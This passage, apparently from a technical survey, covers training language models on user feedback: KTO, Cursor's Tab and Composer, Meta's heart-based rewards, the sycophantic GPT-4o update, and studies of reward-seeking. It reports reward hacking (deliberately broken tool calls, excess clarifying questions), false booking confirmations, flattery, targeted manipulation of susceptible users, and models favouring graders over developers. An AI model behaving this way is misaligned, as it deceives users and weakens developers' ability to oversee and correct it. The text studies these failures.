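r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then gives the example a value v:

desirable: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

undesirable: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), z₀ is the reference point, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Each λ weights one kind of label. Training minimises the average of λ − v, using the λ for each example's label.

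In theory, z₀ is the policy's KL distance from the reference policy. Measuring it would require many new answers, so the program estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the program uses 0.

#### How KTO differs from the direct loop

Taking the slope of the loss gives KTO's update:

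Δw = ± α × λ × β × σ(1 − σ) × (the rate at which log π(y | x) changes with w)

The sign is plus for a desirable answer and minus for an undesirable one. This is the direct loop's update with an extra factor, σ(1 − σ), which is largest, at 0.25, when r equals z₀. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.10 when r is 20 above or below z₀, and to 0.007 at a gap of 50. Once the policy has become much more likely to give an approved answer, further training on that answer has almost no effect.

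The factor also shrinks when the policy has become much less likely to give an approved answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such an answer may have the wrong label, so ignoring it can help. But the policy may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

The reference point z₀ affects only the strength of an update, because the program treats it as a constant when calculating the slope. It can't change a label's sign, whereas a baseline in the direct loop can turn a weak approval into a disapproval.

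One experiment shows why the extra factor matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve σ with a straight line, which gives every label the same strength, as in the direct loop. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 46.3% before KTO, 52.6% after standard KTO, and 6.1% after KTO with the straight line. The score probably fell because a straight line keeps rewarding the policy for making undesirable answers less likely, however unlikely they already are.

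KTO is also offline: it learns from a fixed collection of answers, which another model may have written. People don't rate new answers from the policy during training. This makes training easier to run and check, but the policy can't learn from ratings of its latest mistakes, as it can in the direct loop.

#### How KTO differs from DPO

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Its loss is

−log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

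so the rejected answer plays the part of the reference point. KTO can use a single answer with a single label, which is all that a thumb button provides. But a judge's strictness cancels out when the judge compares two answers, and KTO has no such protection.

Even so, KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers and gave the rest 13.33 times the weight. This makes KTO useful for products whose users press one button far more often than the other.

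Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which gave chosen answers +1 and rejected answers −1, then trained with a version of PPO that clipped the updates. It did surprisingly well, matching DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. Together with the straight-line result, this suggests that limiting the size of the updates matters more than whether the labels come in pairs.

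Most of the labels, though, came from comparisons. The researchers labelled the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. When they trained KTO on only one answer per prompt, GPT-4 preferred KTO's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, which had more data. Each figure had a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiments also don't show how well KTO would handle thumbs from a product's users, who might be as unreliable as eBay's shoppers.

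Later work has used the same kind of label in other settings. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. Newer tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues give more mixed support for their claim that a good model can skip supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B Instruct scored 20.4% on BIG-Bench Hard after KTO alone and 32.4% when a supervised stage came first, although KTO alone did better on a benchmark that measures which answers a judge prefers. The two versions used different values of β, which may explain part of the gap.

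### Cursor Tab

Tab, the autocomplete feature in Cursor's code editor, is the clearest example of a direct loop in a commercial product. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and either shows it or shows nothing. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains the model on these responses. The figures below are Cursor's own. Cursor released the new model on September 12, 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

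In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. A policy that maximises the reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection would have put the threshold at 50%. The threshold depends on these two values because the reward for showing nothing is fixed at 0. The real reward also takes into account the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

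Cursor trained its policy both to write suggestions and to learn when to write nothing. It could instead have trained a separate model to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had a filter like this in 2022, which skipped suggestions that scored below 15%.

#### Why the marks must be fresh

The direct loop's update is correct on average only if the current policy chose the actions, because each action must appear in the data as often as the current policy takes it. Suppose an old version of Tab showed a certain suggestion in 50% of cases, and the current version shows it in 10%. The old records would contain that suggestion five times as often as new ones, so its marks would count five times too much.

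Deep COACH's correction, the new probability divided by the old one, would scale these marks by 0.2. But for a long suggestion, the correction is the product of these ratios for all the tokens. If each of 20 tokens has become 10% more likely, the factor is 6.7, and a few records with large factors can dominate the update. Cursor avoids the problem by sending each new version of the model to users and collecting new marks before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

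Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle, so no single programmer's response has much influence.

#### What the new model changed

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

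Acceptance rate can be a misleading goal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on it could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. For Copilot's suggestions of what to edit next, it used reinforcement learning with a grader it had designed, instead of live feedback from users.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's loop, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Each request produces one suggestion and one mark, so the developers used PPO without a critic instead of GRPO, which needs several answers to the same prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, passing a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But a language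 model stood in for the users and also graded the results, so the test is weak evidence of how the loop would work with real programmers.

### Composer's live training

In 2026, Cursor extended live training to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Composer learns mostly in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but simulating the programmer is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor adds training on real use.

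In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It updates the weights, runs the new version through a set of tests, and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, short enough to keep the data almost entirely on-policy.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest for a product at this scale, and Cursor published no margins of error. Composer's loop may also be less direct than Tab's, because a program has to infer from a message whether the user is dissatisfied.

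#### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must follow a set format. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to write broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

For example, suppose Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Trying the task earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Breaking the tool call removes the example from the training data, which is effectively a reward of 0, so training favours broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and giving them negative rewards.

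#### Clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it didn't write couldn't earn a penalty. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

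Tab's reward of 0 for silence creates the same kind of incentive, but intentionally, because showing nothing is better than showing a suggestion the programmer probably doesn't want. An assistant that takes bookings could develop Composer's problem if users often gave thumbs-down to wrong guesses and rarely rated questions. It would then learn to ask questions even when the request was clear.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each hack points developers to a problem they need to fix. This argument depends on the reward reflecting what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, and also on developers tracking the right metrics. Both of these hacks left traces that were easy to count, but a hack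 that users liked would be much harder to notice.

### Learning from what users write next

Users often give more information after a reply than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can convey. They correct the code, ask again or explain what went wrong. Several recent methods use this information instead of reducing it to a rating.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers eventually kept. Their program waits until the programmer has finished editing the place where the model made a suggestion, then records the code there. A second language model trims this code to the part that would have been useful at the time. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the completion model to write that part, so even a rejected suggestion can lead to an example of the right answer.

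About one training example in eleven is empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With more empty examples, the model suggested nothing too often. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate wasn't just the result of fewer suggestions. Dong and colleagues didn't compare Echo with training on acceptances and rejections, so we don't know which works better. They also note that the code a programmer keeps may be a quick workaround.

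Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, worked with written comments. They point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they call for different changes. Their method trains a model to produce an answer when given the prompt and the comment that the answer received. Users can then ask for the kind of answer that gets a favourable comment. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer is proportional to

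π_ref(answer | prompt) × P(favourable comment | prompt, answer)

Say the booking assistant starts with probabilities of 0.7 for guessing, 0.2 for asking and 0.1 for declining, and these get a favourable comment 30%, 80% and 10% of the time. Multiplying each probability by its rate of favourable comments gives 0.21, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. In early experiments, the method matched or beat GRPO with numerical rewards.

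#### A separate mark for each word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message to work out which words in a reply were wrong. The model calculates the probability of each word in its reply twice, once as before and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The advantage of each word is

A = log π(word | prompt, next message, earlier words) − log π(word | prompt, earlier words)

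Suppose the user answers "Your table is ready for Saturday" with "I asked for Friday". When the model is given that message, the probability it assigns to "Saturday" might fall from 0.20 to 0.01, an advantage of −3.0, while the probability of "ready" might stay at 0.70, an advantage of 0. The update then makes "Saturday" less likely without changing the probability of "ready", which a single thumbs-down couldn't do.

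If the next message is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities are almost the same and the model learns almost nothing. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. This is also a sensible way to handle users who move on without commenting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its answers with another model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

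When trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and its score on the difficult prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Older OpenAI models had written the responses in all these conversations, so the data was off-policy. The results might be better if a model learned from replies to its own messages.

The researchers tested live learning with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Adapting this quickly could be risky with real users, because the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

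## Where approval and quality come apart

All these methods train a policy to win approval, which helps users only if they approve of good replies. Suppose the booking assistant gets an error from the restaurant's system. If it admits this, 20% of users press thumbs-up. If it claims to have booked the table, 90% do, because they won't learn the truth until Friday. The direct loop will teach this assistant to lie. So will a pipeline with a perfect reward model, because the model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up, and its predictions of 0.2 and 0.9 are correct. A reward model can't correct a mistake that most users share. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is a different problem, in which the reward model mispredicted its judges' ratings.

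### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the company trained a model to earn more of them. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but the researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts better predicted whether new users came back. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot probably both add hearts and return.

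The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether each would get a heart. They labeled replies without a heart as 0 and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated closely with the actual change in hearts (0.95).

They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each copy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

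| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert comparisons, so they don't measure how much worse users found the replies. But the decline in helpfulness is clear, and safety scores fell too.

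People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this pattern correctly. The policy then started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both copies trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original.

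The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. The copy with the highest weight wrote about 21,000 more replies containing "bye" per million. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts, out of an increase of 280. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

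### Thumbs for social characters

Meta found related problems in a product where users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind it. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers also trained separate models to predict user behavior, including whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals largely agreed with the annotators' preferences between versions of the chatbot.

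But the thumbs model was unsuitable as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumb button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. In the booking example, "Which restaurant?" would get no rating and the confirmation would get a thumbs-up. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scores the question poorly, although nobody disliked it, and comes to favour long answers over questions. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, asking too many questions because its reward penalised only edits.

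Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model favoured flattery and farewells. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict the rating from the activity alone. It could also use how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

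These last two shortcuts do less harm if a program compares only replies to the same message, because the activity and the earlier conversation are then the same for every reply. But a reply can still score higher if it makes the conversation look more like a popular activity, such as when a character turns an ordinary question into a flirtation.

Version 12 showed that a rising score can be misleading. Meta measured each new version by how often a reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long trial, the share of users who were active barely changed (+0.05%), and active users engaged 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

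Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting of the reward model and don't claim that thumbs feedback caused it. In response, they aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning.

The failure and the problems in the thumbs model also persuaded them not to use predicted thumbs for reinforcement learning. They kept the predictions for ranking candidates. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, reward models rank them, and the best one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning if its score is high enough. Thumbs help to choose among replies that a model already writes, and the annotators' preferences still have the most influence on the ranking. This limits the damage from a misleading thumb, though a small bias could still build up if every new version learns from examples chosen in the same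 way.

Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the policy. When Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the researchers had to clean up the prompts too.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering version of GPT-4o combined several changes, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the problem. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal,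 which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably made the shift worse. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Besides complimenting users, the model supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it to everyone on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

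OpenAI later said it was wrong to trust the small trial over its expert testers' doubts. It has since said that behaviour problems can block a release even when the measurements look good, and it has begun adding sycophancy tests to its checks.

OpenAI's account gives no reward weights and no comparison with a version trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it doesn't show that this feedback alone made GPT-4o sycophantic. Still, the case shows that a reward model, several other rewards and a trial with real users can all fail to stop a fault that users like.

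### Customers who couldn't see the result

Approval can mislead because the program may misread what a user meant, or because the user may sincerely approve of a failure. Kongsilp (2026) separates these two problems in *Learning through Discernment*. In the experiment, small language models worked on tasks by day and were fine-tuned each night on the attempts that had been accepted. In some runs, a separate model accepted or rejected attempts by reading the user's reaction without seeing the work. In others, acceptance depended on the true outcome, as measured by the benchmark.

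In a simulated online shop, the customers knew whether they had got what they wanted, and the main problem was that the reader misread their reactions. One shopper warmly thanked the assistant for trying, although it had bought nothing, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the model mostly stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such failures on the first night.

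Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for approval, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 of runs trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still almost all correct, but they produced only about two a day. The cause of the decline is unknown.

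Reading users' reactions more accurately didn't help in a customer service test, where another language model played the customers. The customers asked the assistant to change bookings and orders, but couldn't see the database that recorded the changes. One customer asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't cancel them all, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader correctly recognised the thanks as sincere, so the failed conversation became a training example. Of the conversations accepted for training, 80% were failures.

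| Model size and judge | Accepted conversations that succeeded | Test tasks solved on day 0 | Test tasks solved on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, customer's reaction | 20% | 23% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 100% | 23% | 13% |
| 0.6 billion, customer's reaction | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 100% | 21% | 13% |

Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score, so misleading thanks from customers can't explain the whole decline. About three-quarters of the correct feedback came from airline tasks, and the larger model seems to have lost other skills as a result. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The contrast is clearest on airline tasks, where the larger model ended at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

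The share of failures was so high partly because the models usually failed. Before any training, the reader found clear approval after 50% of successful shop-order conversations and only 6% of failed ones. But if a model completes 10% of its tasks, 1,000 conversations yield 50 approved successes and 54 approved failures, so training on the approved conversations would reinforce more failures than successes.

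For airline tasks, approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). One likely reason is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers rarely respond to a refusal with approval.

These were small models with simulated customers, and a stronger model that completed most of its tasks would be thanked for fewer failures. But the limit doesn't depend on the model's size, because no reader of the feedback can recover information that the customer never had.

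### A few susceptible users

Some users can also be easier to please than others, and a policy can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. They trained in repeated rounds, collecting new conversations and feedback after each one.

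In one of their tests, which was almost the same as the booking example, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark the assistant down for mentioning the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

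In another test, simulated users told the model about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background information in the conversation. In the main version, this information suggested that they were gullible, but the effect also appeared without that hint.

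The direct loop's arithmetic shows how 2% can be enough. Suppose encouragement gets an average mark of +0.8 from susceptible users and −0.8 from the others. If the policy can't tell the groups apart, encouragement averages 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.98 × 0.8 = −0.77, so the policy learns to avoid it. If the policy can tell them apart, each group has its own average, and encouragement becomes more probable with susceptible users and less probable with the others. A smaller susceptible group gives the policy fewer examples to learn from, but encouragement still averages +0.8 within that group.

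The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. In the booking test, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and one that targeted 2% of users, because those tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

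The users were simulated, and some gave feedback that real people might not. But the result requires only a small minority of users to give such feedback, which is plausible for a product with millions of users. Paid annotators are somewhat safer judges because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge a reply, so it can't tailor the reply to them.

### Whether the policy learns to seek approval

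An assistant that falsely confirms bookings may have learned a habit of writing a confirmation after every booking request, or it may have learned to work out what the user will approve of and write that. Both produce the same behavior until something changes, such as users starting to call the restaurant to check. An assistant with the habit will then keep lying until enough thumbs-downs have changed it. One that seeks approval can stop as soon as it learns about the calls, but it will still lie to anyone who doesn't check.

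In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against assuming that training produces a policy whose goal is reward. In policy-gradient methods, the reward multiplies an update to the policy but isn't an input the policy receives. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, so a thumbs-up for asking a question can make the assistant more inclined to ask questions without giving it any desire for a thumbs-up.

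Turner set a demanding standard for calling an agent a "reward optimizer". The agent must reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He also limited his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy without planning through a model of the world. His argument doesn't cover an agent like TAMER's, which pursues predicted approval by design. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

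The same arithmetic can also strengthen approval-seeking. A language model is trained on a lot of text about people, ratings and tests, so it can sometimes reason about what a judge wants. If that reasoning leads to a reply that earns a thumbs-up, the update makes the reasoning more likely too. Turner's argument shows that training needn't produce a policy that seeks approval, but it doesn't rule one out. Whether training produces such a policy depends on how often the policy reasons this way and how often the resulting replies earn a thumbs-up compared with other replies.

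Reward hacking is often mistaken for proof of reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with examples. A game-playing agent steered its boat in circles to collect points, which is reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model might consider cheating on its tests but decide against it because a grader would probably notice, which is reward-seeking without reward hacking. By this standard, Meta's chatbot was reward hacking when it said goodbye too often, but it may have just picked up a habit without seeking reward.

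#### A test that sets the grader against the developer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented articles and textbooks. If the articles describe a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in code, the model may start writing loops that way. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that the model might then be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have concluded that users like that style too.

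The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred style X while the developer preferred style Y, and a second copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (share of X when the grader prefers X) − (share of X when the grader prefers Y)

If the first copy used style X in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

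They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, even against users or developers. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, stayed near zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept that promise in the late version than in the early one.

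Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they understood better. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The method also identified whether a model had been trained to please users, graders or the developer in a simple programming test.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. They don't show that the model meets Turner's standard, because a model can give some weight to a grader without reliably putting reward ahead of the task. The graders in the invented articles were also automatic, and nobody has yet used this test on a model trained mainly on users' thumbs.

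The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was a course project on a different model, so both results may be right.

#### Why varied training might matter

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant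 even when it starts out very rare.

A rough calculation with the direct loop's update shows why. Suppose the policy has a different useful habit for each kind of task, which it uses in 10% of attempts at that task. It also has a general strategy of working out what the judge wants, which it uses in 0.1% of attempts at every task. The habits and the general strategy all earn equal approval, and all kinds of task are equally common. With ten kinds of task, each habit appears in 1% of all attempts, so it initially gains strength ten times as fast as the general strategy. With 100 kinds, each habit and the general strategy initially gain strength at the same rate. With 1,000 kinds, each habit appears in only 0.01% of attempts, so the general strategy initially gains strength ten times as fast as any one habit.

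A chatbot's users ask about almost everything, and pleasing the user earns reward in nearly every conversation. If the prediction is right, training on thumbs feedback is a likely place for approval-seeking to appear. The evidence so far is mixed. The models that Williams and colleagues trained tailored their replies to individual users, which looks like approval-seeking. But when asked to reason before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. That fits a learned habit accompanied by an excuse, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it chose its answer.

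The dispute matters for how developers correct a model. A thumbs-down can weaken a bad habit, but if the model seeks approval, it may only teach the model what the judge objects to. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could also do well in safety tests to gain the grader's approval, then behave differently when nobody is grading.

### Better judges, more signals and later measures

The most direct remedy is to let users see the result they are judging. If the booking assistant displayed the restaurant's confirmation, users would give a false claim a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the outcome, and ignoring unclear reactions. When users can't check the outcome, a program should check it if possible. Asking the model to judge its own work isn't a good substitute. In Kongsilp's online shop, models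 that did this improved for about a week and then declined, even when they could also read the customers' reactions.

Developers can also combine approval with other signals, but the method matters. Han and colleagues used each reward model on its own set of prompts. When the chatbot was trained on prompts chosen for the hearts reward, the helpfulness reward didn't score its answers, so it could limit unnecessary goodbyes only indirectly, through the shared weights. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the same answer has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye at the end of a conversation could still be rewarded, while one in the middle would get no reward. This works better than adding the scores together, because no number of hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. It still depends on a helpfulness model that gives low scores to unhelpful answers. The filter in the experiments by Williams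 and colleagues shows how a policy can shift to behaviour that a second judge misses.

Later measures can catch faults that users don't notice at first. A customer may thank an assistant for recommending a useless product and then return it, or later find that a restaurant reservation was never made. Kongsilp suggests learning from actions such as returns and cancellations because people don't do these things to be polite. But these signals arrive late, and it may be hard to tell which reply caused them. Han and colleagues found that distant outcomes, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict than heart reactions.

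Measuring later outcomes isn't always better, either. Meta judged its social characters by how much people used them, but someone may use a chatbot more because it is good company or because they have become dependent on it. Training a policy to produce later outcomes also rewards it for influencing them, which MONA is designed to avoid. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, although their own attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to show this. Developers can avoid part of this risk by using later outcomes to decide whether to release a model, but not to calculate the reward.
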